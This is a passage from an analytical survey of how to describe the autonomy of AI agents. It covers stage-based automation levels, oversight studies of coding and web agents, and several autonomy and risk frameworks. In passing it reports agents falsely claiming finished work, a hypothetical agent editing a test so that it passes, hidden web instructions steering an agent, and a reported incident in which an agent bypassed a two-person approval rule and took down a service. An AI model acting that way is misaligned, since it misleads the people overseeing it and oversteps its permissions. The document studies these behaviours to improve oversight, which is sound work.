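Another contributor, Naikar, objected that levels describe only who currently does what, while designers also need to know who can do what. Ceilings partly answer this objection, but they specify permission, which can differ from ability. For example, a controller may be allowed to take back a task that she no longer has the skill to perform.

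Much of this dispute concerns design, and levels are easier to defend as a way to describe systems. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that Sheridan, who helped create the levels, has said he never intended them as "a prescription for designing automation". Even Cummings, who saw no other use for levels in design, accepted them for classifying systems. Kaber suggests using levels early in a project to identify feasible ways to divide the work, and using coactive design to work out the details and test prototypes. This is a sensible division, though he presents it as a proposal and notes that some of the methods were still under development.

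### Two connected control loops

*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) describes the shared process in more detail. It starts from the control loop, a cycle of comparing the current state with a desired one, acting to reduce the difference, and checking again. A technician or an automatic controller runs such a loop to keep an industrial oven at the right temperature. In the model, a person and an AI system can both contribute to the loop's three functions: input (the current state), reference (the desired state) and output (the action).

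Schrills and Franke describe one quality each for the input, reference and output of a loop that includes a person and a machine. They call these input adequacy, reference consonance and output operativity. Input is adequate only if the loop includes the relevant information from both. In emergency care, for example, an algorithm may use health records to predict what resources a patient will need, while the staff may know that the patient does not speak the local language and will need extra help. For reference consonance, the person's priorities and the machine's objective need not be identical, but they should not contradict each other on important aims and methods.

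The reference function points to a gap in the four-stage model, which has no entry for the goal. Two route planners could have the same level at every stage even if one minimised travel time and the other minimised tolls. A driver who refuses to pay tolls would have to correct the first planner much more often.

Schrills and Franke present their model as a framework for design and do not claim to have validated it. They leave open whether the three qualities are independent of one another, how to measure them, and whether they predict people's behaviour better than established concepts such as trust and workload.

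### Can a profile include the relationship?

A profile could include some of what the critics want as further entries. A designer can check software features such as whether a coding agent shows its plan before changing any files, whether the user can alter one step or undo the changes, and how quickly a stop command takes effect. The 0 to 4 scale already covers approval and reporting, and separate entries would add the user's power to edit, interrupt or reverse the agent's work.

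Whether such features give a user control also depends on the user. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study and the testers in Anthropic's often let through actions they could have refused. Predictability varies even more from person to person, because an engineer who has used an agent for a year may anticipate actions that would surprise a newcomer. An entry that rated the agent "easy to direct" could be right for the engineer and wrong for the newcomer.

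A profile could still include such entries, because it describes a system in one use and can name the intended user. But someone would have to reassess them whenever the user changed, and a system with an operator, a team leader and a commander might need three sets. Recording how well each party can observe, predict and direct the other at all four stages would take 24 entries beyond the four levels.

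A separate entry for control also makes profiles harder to rank. A surgical robot is more automated than a mousetrap but leaves the person more control. If less human control counts as more autonomy, neither profile dominates the other.

A more modest profile would record only the features that let a user see, change, stop or undo the machine's work. For the coding agent, it might state that the agent shows its plan before changing any files, that a stop command takes effect before the next tool call, and that the user can restore earlier versions of her files. The developer would have to test the agent with people like her to find out whether she would notice a bad plan in time.

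## Do the four stages fit a language-model agent?

A language-model agent uses one model for all four stages, so a stage describes what the agent is doing at a given moment. Giving each stage its own automation level makes sense only if a person can allow one kind of work while restricting another.

### One task, three profiles

Suppose a coding agent works on an online shop's software. One of the software's tests (short programs that check other code) has started to fail because a refund that should be $20.00 comes out as $20.01. The user asks the agent to fix the fault and release the fix.

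| Stage | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Runs the test, reads the error message and opens the refund code |
| Information analysis | Works out that the code splits the refund between three items and rounds each share to $6.67 |
| Decision selection | Chooses to give the last item whatever remains after the first two |
| Action implementation | Edits the file and releases the new version |

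After the edit, the agent runs the test again, which takes it back to the first stage.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's loop into planning, acting and observing the outcome. Observing corresponds to information acquisition and acting to action implementation, but planning covers both analysis and decision selection. The agent may diagnose the rounding error and choose a fix in a single piece of text, without a pause for a person to step in. This is awkward for a profile because the human-factors experiments support the boundary between analysis and decisions better than any other. A designer who wants a checkpoint there has to make the agent stop and report its diagnosis before it chooses a fix.

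Haase and Pokutta (2025), in *Beyond Static Responses*, match language-model systems to a different cycle, the military strategist John Boyd's "observe, orient, decide, act". Its four phases look much like the four stages, but the two schemes classify simple systems differently. In Haase and Pokutta's scheme, a model that summarises an email on request only "acts", because it produces text, whereas in the four-stage model it analyses information. To apply the stages to an agent, we first have to say what counts as an action. Here it means a change to something outside the conversation, such as a file or a customer's account.

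The table gives the agent's profile on the 0 to 4 scale under three sets of rules.

| What the agent may do | Acquisition | Analysis | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only plan | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Edit and release, asking each time | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Run freely | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In all three cases, the agent reads files without telling the user which ones, then reports what it thinks the fault is. If the agent may only plan, the user approves its proposal and then edits the code herself. Designers can enforce this limit by withholding tools; the planner in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), for example, never receives the tools that change files. If the agent has to ask each time, the user sees every edit before it happens and approves the release. If the agent runs freely, she reads about the new version afterwards.

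Developers at the company Zup have found uses for three modes of its coding agent. The agent started with two: in one, developers approved every edit and command, and in the other, it ran with few interruptions. According to *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026), the team later added a planning mode because developers wanted to check the agent's strategy on complex tasks before it changed anything.

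Each profile in the table is at least as high at every stage as the one above it, so a single number from 1 to 3 would describe the three just as well. Agents that follow a written procedure don't fit this order. *Agent-S* (2025) describes an agent that handles sellers' blocked listings in an online marketplace. Its procedure lists what to check, and which message to send or ticket to open for each result. People made most of the choices when they wrote the procedure, so decision selection might be at 1 and action implementation at 3. The agent that may only plan has a higher level for decisions and a lower one for actions, so neither profile ranks above the other.

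### Steps that belong to two stages

While looking for the cause of the rounding error, the agent might search the web. The search gathers information, but it also sends another company a query that could contain some of the shop's private code. A page the agent opens may contain hidden instructions that steer it. Even running a test can change something, since a badly written refund test might send a customer real money.

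Developers already have to approve some information gathering as if it were action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. The highest share, 36%, said they often approved access to the internet, outside services or connected tools this way. The lowest, 21%, said the same about reading passwords and other sensitive files. The respondents came from social media and a paid survey site, so these shares may not hold for developers in general.

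One solution is to apply the rules for both stages to any step that belongs to both. If the shop lets the agent gather information freely but wants to approve its actions, the agent can read the refund code without asking but needs approval for a web search. The drawback is that information acquisition then has two levels, 4 for the shop's own files and 2 for the web.

### Plans and next steps

An agent's decisions are nested in layers. In the refund task, the goal is to pay customers the right amount, the plan is to change how the code splits the money, and the next step might be to open a particular file. A user who approves the plan still leaves most of the steps to the agent. Anthropic found a similar division in Claude Code sessions, where people made most of the planning decisions and few of the execution decisions. A single entry for decision selection has to average the layers or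 ignore all but one.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what happens when people take part in planning, execution, or both. The study recruited 248 people online, split them into four groups of 60 to 64, and gave each person six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each main step into one action. The first group accepted the agent's plan and actions unchanged. The second could edit the plan, the third could check and change each action, and the fourth could do both.

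The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was flawed and three where it was sound. The table shows the share of correct outcomes for three of the tasks and the average for all six.

| Task | Neither | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip to Japan (sound plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
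| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency task needed two exchanges, but the agent's plan put both into one step, so the agent carried out only one. Checking the actions did not help, because participants could change an action but not add one. Some participants who could edit the plan split the step in two and got the right result. In the travel task, the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request, and only participants who checked its actions could correct this. The alarm plan was already right, and participants who edited it often made it worse.

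He and colleagues had predicted that involvement at either point would improve both the results and people's judgement of when to trust the agent. The data supported none of their four hypotheses. The averages in the last row do not differ significantly. Most participants trusted the flawed plans, and in the three tasks that had them, no group's judgement of whether to trust the plan was correct more than 27% of the time. Editing plans also made the work more mentally demanding and more frustrating, and people who took part in a stage felt less confident about it.

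The results for individual tasks support separate entries better than the averages do. Editing the plan fixed a fault in the plan, checking actions fixed a fault in the actions, and neither substituted for the other. These effects were statistically significant, although the analysis of the travel task excluded plans that people had made worse. Each kind of fault appears in only one task, so the pattern needs to be replicated.

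However, the experiment compared human involvement at two layers of decision, the plan and the next step, rather than strictly in decision selection and action implementation. A person who rejected an action and specified another was making a choice, which the software still carried out. If a profile is to have an extra entry, the distinction between these two layers is the best-supported reason to add one.

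The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. Even with a high-quality plan, it got the wrong result in about a third of cases, mostly because it chose an invalid action or filled in a wrong detail. The accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to how agents perform today. The findings about people may last longer, since a plan that looks neat can still be wrong. If agents now produce sound plans more often, more tasks will resemble the alarm task, in which editing could do little to improve the plan and could easily make it worse.

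#### Studies with newer agents

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising agents that operate a computer, with 48 participants working on the live web. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people did not become correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they could see them. This again suggests that controlling the plan differs from controlling the steps.

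*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system for co-planning, in which a person and an agent write the plan together and the user must accept it before the agent starts. The paper suggests that co-planning could let people watch the agent less closely later on. Chen and colleagues' results give some reason to expect fewer problems after a good plan, but less reason to think that a user who has agreed to a plan will catch those that remain.

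Experienced developers seem to work at both layers. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) describes 13 developers observed at work. Eleven controlled the design of new features by writing or revising a plan, and the other two were only debugging. Two plans had more than 70 steps, but the developers had the agent carry them out in small chunks so they could keep control.

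Systems with a level of 2 for the plan can still give users very different amounts of influence over it. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype, tried out with 13 people, that shows the plan as a diagram of linked tasks. Users can ask for a new plan, ask for changes to one part, or edit the boxes and links themselves. In the earlier *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), scientists and an agent could alternate between planning and carrying out steps in a shared document. Another product might offer only "approve" and "reject". All three would get a 2, much as the two rubble-crossing robots had the same profile.

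### How often the agent asks

A pilot may get one or two collision warnings in a career, whereas an agent may repeat its loop hundreds of times in one request. If the agent has to ask before every step, the user does little but answer, but if it reports only at the end, an early mistake can spoil every later step.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked for a schedule of checks between these extremes. They first watched eight people supervise agents and noticed a common routine. A person checks the result, looks back for the first wrong step, corrects it, and has the agent redo everything from there. They then built a model that estimates how long each part of this routine takes and how likely each step is to go wrong, and places checks to minimise the expected total time.

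Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 2 of an eight-step shopping task, and each step takes 20 seconds. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps. If she also checks after step 4, the agent has to redo only three, which saves 80 seconds. But the extra check takes her time, and it doesn't help if the mistake comes at step 8.

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people and a simulated agent that made planted errors. Compared with a single check at the end, the schedule reduced average task time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.5%). It saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but tasks with late errors took 4.5% longer. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks. The experiment had no group that approved every step, so it does not show how much time the schedule saves compared with step-by-step approval.

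The best schedule depends on the agent's reliability. The simulated shopping agent got each step right 87.5% of the time, so it would finish eight steps without an error in about 34% of attempts (0.875⁸). An agent that got 99% of its steps right would do so 92% of the time and would need fewer checks, but its chance of finishing 100 steps without an error would be 37%. Better agents may need as much checking as older ones if people give them longer tasks.

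The four levels do not record how much work an agent does between the points at which a person is involved. Two agents can both be at level 2 for action implementation when one asks before every edit and the other asks before every batch of 20. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) define autonomy by the length of this interval. They sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found every kind at both low and high autonomy. At high autonomy, the incidents included harm to people who had never used the agent and actions that nobody could undo. Such reports cannot show how often agents fail, because most failures never become public. But they suggest that a longer interval changes what a person can still do about a failure, so a profile should state the interval.

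### What the user can see of the analysis

In the three profiles for the refund task, analysis is at level 3 because the agent reports its diagnosis. On an aircraft, designers decide what a display shows, so a pilot can know which readings it includes. An agent writes its own report and may leave out an interpretation that turned out to matter. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a test of whether monitoring tools can find such choices, for example an assumption the agent made because its instructions were incomplete. In the refund task, if the agent assumes that the test is right and the code is wrong but mentions only the rounding, the reported part of its analysis is at level 3 and the unreported part is at level 4.

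Showing people more detail does not solve the problem, because they struggle to use it. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of an agent's actions. The researchers then designed an interface to help people find errors. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the interface improved participants' confidence more than their accuracy. Several practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because reading it took too much time or attention.

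Watching an agent's analysis can also distract people from its actions. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people who supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as misleading defaults. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its actions. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent, but dividing their attention between the plan and the actions made them less aware of the manipulation.

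A level for analysis is therefore harder to verify than levels for the other stages. An administrator can look up whether an agent needs approval to edit a file. But to check whether the agent reports its analysis, she would have to compare its reports with what it relied on, some of which may never appear in text.

### Permission in place of execution

At the lower levels of the original scale, a person carries out the action herself. This is rare with agents. Participants in He and colleagues' study overrode the agent 445 times, but even then they filled in a form and the software performed the action. Except for agents that may only plan, the level at the last stage usually depends on whether the agent needs permission, and levels 0 and 1 are mostly unused.

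Asking a person to approve an action gives weaker protection than having them carry it out themselves. A developer can click "approve" without reading the command, whereas a controller who gives a clearance by voice has to read it aloud.

Wu and colleagues found that people who check an agent's code carefully do not necessarily check its actions. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, and the difference was not significant. However, developers who looked at line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code approved four types of action more carefully, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a comparison gives people something concrete to check.

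Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents. However, the developers reported their own habits, and those who had heard of incidents may simply have been more aware of how carelessly they approved actions.

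A careful user can also lack the information she needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may not be in the action she is approving. Suppose the refund agent asks to read some customer records, and an hour later asks to send a log file to an outside service. Each request looks harmless, but if the agent has copied the records into the log, approving the second request gives the outside service customers' data.

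An agent may also be technically able to do things that the rules don't permit. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 incident in which Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took down a cloud service in mainland China for about 13 hours. Action implementation was at level 2 under the company's rule, but at level 3 or 4 given the access the agent had. An entry for this stage should be based on what the software enforces.

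The last two entries are also linked in practice, because one click can set both. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a user who approves a plan also chooses whether the agent will need approval for the edits that follow.

### Are the information stages always high?

The first two entries stayed at 4 and 3 in all three versions of the refund agent, partly because the agent runs in a loop. The model needs the result of each step before it can choose the next, so the agent would stall if a person had to fetch or interpret every result. If all agents were like this, the two entries would not distinguish one agent from another, and a profile could drop them.

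Information acquisition has clear exceptions. *Data Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that manage and analyse data, distinguishes systems that mainly make suggestions from those at the next level, which can directly access the database and its monitoring information. People have to supply much of what the suggestion-making systems work on. Users also create exceptions: in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025), some people controlled what information an agent could reach, and one used a separate device to restrict its permissions. The agent for blocked listings looks up a seller's status but has to ask the seller for the listing's number.

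A stronger case is a lawyer who gives an agent twelve contracts and no other access. She chooses all the documents, which is level 0, and the agent extracts the relevant clauses without listing what it passed over, which is level 4. The agent's level for acquisition therefore depends on whether acquisition means choosing the sources or reading them. Knowing which sources an agent can reach is more useful than knowing who gathers the information. The lawyer can act on a short description such as "only these twelve contracts", but she could not learn from a number between 0 and 4 whether the agent can also see her other clients' files.

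Low levels of automation are harder to find at the analysis stage. They occur when the user has already done the analysis, for example when she tells the refund agent which line is wrong and how to rewrite it. Her next request may leave the whole diagnosis to the agent, so the analysis entry describes one request and gives little information about the agent or its settings.

For coding agents that can read a whole project, the informative entries in a profile are mostly those for the last two stages. The first stage is still worth keeping in a general profile because it describes what the agent can access. The second has the weakest case for inclusion because it rarely varies between settings and is hard to check.

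Wu and colleagues' survey raises a more basic doubt about rating autonomy stage by stage. They asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). For testing, 53% of developers chose 4 or 5, compared with 34% for planning, which fits the idea that people keep decisions for themselves. But differences between activities explained only 2% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between developers explained 28%.

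This is not conclusive evidence against profiles, because the activities are not stages. A developer who gives an agent a 4 for testing may let it write the tests but not decide which ones to run. Some of the remaining 70% of the variation may also come from developers who trust an agent with different activities than their colleagues do, which a profile would record. But the result is a reason not to publish one profile for a product as if everyone used it the same way.

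### Goals, checks and stopping

Schrills and Franke's model includes the goal, which the four stages leave out. This omission matters more for language-model agents than for a route planner, which has a fixed objective. An agent gets its goal in ordinary sentences and has to interpret them. "Fix the failing test" doesn't specify whether the refund or the test is wrong, so an agent that took the goal to be a passing test could change the test to expect $20.01. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of respondents said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, making this the most common reason.

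Supervisors do much of the work of preventing this before the loop starts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) lists five functions of a supervisor: planning the task, teaching the machine what to do, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. With an agent, teaching means configuring and prompting it. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) anticipated failures and configured their agents to avoid particular mistakes. A standing instruction never to edit tests would prevent the worst outcome in the refund task without changing any of the four levels.

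The stages partly cover checking the work, since rerunning a test gathers information and reading the result is analysis, but they do not record who decides that the evidence is good enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which programmers oversaw an agent on a task with a planted defect. One participant assumed the solution was correct because the available checks passed, and another asked the agent to write the tests and then ran them. Delegating the tests can work, but an agent that has misunderstood the task may build the same misunderstanding into its tests, which would then pass with a wrong result such as $20.01.

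Agents also report success too early. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers often saw an agent claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. The agent framework in *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) guards against this by examining the files the agent produced instead of accepting its claim. Two agents with the same level at each of the four stages could differ in whether they have this safeguard, and that could matter more to a user than one step on the scale. The user can also agree on the checks in advance. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that testing and validation was among the three most common subjects of the plans that open-source projects had saved with their code.

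An agent also has to stop and ask at the right times. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts users' complaints about agents and puts problems with stopping and resource use in a separate category from overstepping authority. An agent can stay within its authority and still run up a large bill by trying the same repair all night. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 65% wanted agents to pause before changing critical code, and 57% wanted them to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Of those who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted agents to check in when they used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others.

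Stopping is always a possible next step, so it could count as a choice under decision selection. The level for that stage would still not show how the agent decides whether to stop. Suppose two agents run freely on the refund task, both at 4, 3, 3, 3. One continues until every test passes, and the other has instructions to ask whenever a test and the code disagree about what a customer should be paid. Only the second would ask the user before settling on $20.01.

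## Which dimensions do current descriptions of AI agents use?

Few descriptions of AI agents rate the four stages separately. Some instead give each agent a single level of autonomy, and others list autonomy alongside other properties, such as what the agent can affect or how capable it is. The choice depends largely on whether the description is meant to help people design an agent, regulate it or decide whether to deploy it.

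### One level based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes the fullest case for a single scale. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a less capable one can work autonomously on a simple, well-defined task.

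The paper illustrates the choice with a hypothetical agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same at every level. A user asks it to help her understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What happens | Controls the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She plans the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Planning, and starting or approving each action |
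| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, she edits it, and they divide the work | Taking over the agent's work, and a shared view of progress |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks her which topics to explore further | Ways to give detailed feedback |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only for obstacles such as a login page, or to confirm a choice such as the report's format | Approving consequential actions, under conditions she can set |
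| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report alone | An emergency off switch |

A single number is easy to share with people who did not build the agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent can operate. An outside body would test the agent and issue the certificate for a particular model, set of tools and environment. A developer who added a tool for changing databases would have to renew the certificate. Someone assembling a team of agents could check the certificates to avoid choosing only level 1 agents, which would all wait for instructions.

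The scale leaves out agency, which the paper defines as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent's tools limit its agency. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background has low agency and high autonomy. The paper doesn't divide agency into levels, so one level 4 agent might only be able to edit a single document while another could move a company's money.

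The five roles also combine planning with the approval of actions, so they do not suit an agent that follows a written procedure without asking for approval, like the one for blocked marketplace listings. The people who wrote that procedure did the planning, as operators do at level 1, but at that level they would also have to start or approve each action. At level 5 they would only watch, but the agent would do the planning.

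Their proposed test makes an agent's level depend partly on its capability. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without a user, then adds more user involvement in each round until the agent's success rate reaches a threshold. The level depends on the least involvement the agent needs to reach that threshold. If developers only gave the agent a better model, it might need less help and receive a higher level, even though they had made no new decision about the user's role.

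### Agentic profiles

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that regulators need to know more than how independently an agent works. Their "agentic profile" rates an agent from 0 to 5 on four dimensions, each relevant to a different question about how to govern it.

| Dimension | Lowest level | Highest level | Question for regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
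| Autonomy | The agent can act only as a person dictates | It does all tasks without oversight | How closely should people monitor it? |
| Efficacy | It only observes its environment | It has extensive control over a physical environment | How strict should safety requirements be? |
| Goal complexity | It has no goal | It can create its own goals and interpret vague ones | How hard is it to check that the agent does what people want? |
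| Generality | It can do no task | It can do every human cognitive task | Are rules for one sector enough? |

Two of their examples, AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have the same level of autonomy but very different profiles. AlphaGo is Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 language model from Anthropic, rated here with access to tools.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
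|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves without help, though people start the games and deal with technical problems. It can only play Go, its only goal is to win, and it affects nothing beyond a simulated board. Claude 3.5 Sonnet can carry out long sequences of actions in many subject areas and use tools to change things outside the conversation. The other three entries distinguish these two systems, which a single autonomy level would group together.

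These profiles can be as hard to rank as stage profiles. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a Waymo self-driving car at 4, 4, 4 and 2. The car scores higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality, so neither profile dominates the other.

The efficacy entry combines ratings of how much the agent can change its environment and what kind of environment it is. In a simulated environment, people can often reset what the agent has done. In a mediated one, the agent affects the world only through people who act on its output, and in a physical one it acts on objects directly. The paper sets out the combined levels in a grid. An agent that can only observe gets 0 in every environment. For other agents, the level is 1, 2 or 3 for impact, plus 1 if the environment is mediated or 2 if it is physical.

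An agent with complete control of a simulation and a robot with very limited control of real machinery therefore both get a 3. Adding the ratings hides the difference between them, just as averaging the levels of four stages hides the differences between stages. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the grid as a rough guide and say its weights may need to change for particular uses.

Software agents also fit poorly into the three types of environment (simulated, mediated and physical). If a coding agent deletes a shop's live database, the environment is not mediated, because no person has to carry out the agent's decision. It is not physical either, because the agent handles no physical objects, and it is not simulated, because the damage is real. The paper places Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly in a mediated environment, but notes that its tools allow more direct effects.

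The profile mixes what an agent can do with how people supervise it. If a company started approving every action of a general-purpose agent, the agent's autonomy would fall but its generality would stay the same. If the company added tools or a long-term memory, other entries could rise without any change to the underlying model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore recommend reassessing an agent for each deployment.

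### Longer lists

*Defining AI Agents* uses five dimensions to help researchers compare tests of agents: autonomy, interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence, which means staying consistent across memory, context and intentions. The list is useful for deciding what to test, but it gives users little idea of when an agent will ask for permission.

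*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* rates an agent from 1 to 3 on 12 dimensions and also records its level on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale. The dimensions include autonomy, the agent's authority to act, the systems it can reach, the sensitivity of its data and whether anyone can undo its actions. A 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the high-risk tier, whatever its average. For example, a typical decision-support system averages 1.42 but is high-risk because it may handle regulated data, such as medical records.

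This rule prevents many low ratings from outweighing one serious risk, but it makes the result depend heavily on each rating. In ARC's example, an agent that makes purchases and payments gets only a 1 for authority to act, a rating the scale defines as read-only or advisory. Full authority to carry out transactions should get a 3, and that correction alone would move the agent from medium to high risk. Readers can find the mistake because ARC publishes the separate ratings as well as the tier.

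### Autonomy and what the agent can change

In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) keep Feng, McDonald and Zhang's five user roles as the scale for autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang did not divide agency into levels, so Safin and Balta add five, based on what an agent can perceive and affect.

| Agency level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reason about text it receives, without tools |
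| 2 | Use safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields |
| 3 | Read outside sources without changing them |
| 4 | Make outside changes that are easy to undo, such as adding a draft note to a case |
| 5 | Make outside changes that are costly to undo, such as a final submission or a payment |

Safin and Balta argue that designers in regulated work should choose the two levels together. The more independently an agent works, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so it needs to perform its actions reliably alone. An agent that scans new laws and writes briefings can run with little supervision because it cannot alter official records, while one that does alter them is acceptable if an official starts each step. They consider high levels of both the hardest combination to deploy. They also sketch illustrative curves, not based on measurements, that join equally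 workable combinations.

Safin and Balta's scale includes reversibility, which the four stages leave out. An agent that saves a draft without asking and one that sends a final tax return without asking could both be at level 3 for action implementation on the 0 to 4 scale. Safin and Balta would put the draft at agency level 4 and the return at level 5. They treat reversibility as a property of the action, because a person's approval does not make a payment easier to get back.

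Even so, the reversibility rating depends on which harm the designer considers. One of their examples is a public-sector system that sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible office. They rate this action as reversible because recipients can correct a misdirected item. But if the email reveals someone's medical history to the wrong office, nobody can undo the disclosure.

The same system shows why one autonomy level may not cover a whole task. Once the software had become accurate enough, its designers dropped a checkpoint at which an expert confirmed every classification. The system now works at autonomy level 5 when its confidence is high and at level 4, with input from an expert, when its confidence is low. Safin and Balta also let designers add a checkpoint at one step of a workflow without changing the other steps. This is close to a stage profile, but the steps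 are specific to each workflow and don't come from a fixed list.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar pair of dimensions, an agent's impact and the oversight it receives. It rates both by inspecting the orchestration code that runs the agent, which avoids the cost and risk of running the agent on real tasks. Feng, McDonald and Zhang consider this inspection a useful first step but object that it does not capture how the agent and its user interact.

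### Capability and permission

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses two scales to describe agents at the oil company ExxonMobil. One covers what an agent can do, and the other covers what the company allows it to do.

| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or returns a result when called | Does a small task when a person calls it |
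| 2 | Reasons well enough to help with decisions | Gives advice, while people carry out all actions |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a set task | Acts under supervision, with approval, a way to undo actions or other safeguards |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work towards a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
| 5 | Runs whole operations and adapts to changes | Makes and carries out decisions under policies set in advance |

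Reviewers assess capability first, and the result sets the highest autonomy they may allow. An agent at C4 can have no more than A4. Reviewers then check whether the risk is acceptable at that level and, if it isn't, lower the autonomy level until it is. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers must redesign the application. The procedure resembles the one Parasuraman and colleagues proposed for aviation, but it produces one permitted level for the whole application instead of one for each stage.

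ExxonMobil's agent for repairing gaps in drilling data is at C4 and A3. It can find a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair, but a bad repair could corrupt other data, so a person approves consequential actions. Another system, which helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year, is at C3 and A2 because its advice may lead to irreversible physical changes, such as installing wrong-sized equipment in a well.

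Zheng and colleagues want permissions to stay useful as models improve. If the company gains or loses confidence in the data agent, reviewers can change the allowed level without reassessing the agent's capability. A single scale for both capability and permission would imply that a better model should automatically have more freedom.

Using capability as a ceiling is more debatable. A simple program that recognises one fault and restarts a server might be at C1, which would limit it to A1 and require a person to call it each time. In Feng, McDonald and Zhang's view, a limited system can reasonably run alone if its task is simple enough. The ceiling is easier to justify for agents with open-ended tasks, where weak planning can cause many kinds of failure.

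### Ladders that turn stages into levels

Moving from A2 to A3 adds a stage of work, because an agent at A2 advises and an agent at A3 acts. The rating, which started as a measure of independence, therefore also measures how far through the task the agent goes.

Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026) give a clearer example for chemistry laboratories in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*. They wanted to avoid calling every system with a chat interface an autonomous laboratory.

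| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposes information or procedures | Choose and carry out every action |
| 2 | Also uses software, databases or code | Carry out all physical work |
| 3 | Generates procedures that control equipment | Authorise key steps or deal with exceptions |
| 4 | Chooses and runs experiments, using the results to choose more | Define a safe range in advance |
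| 5 | Revises plans, recovers from failures and pursues longer projects | Intervene rarely, and set limits on safety, resources and access |

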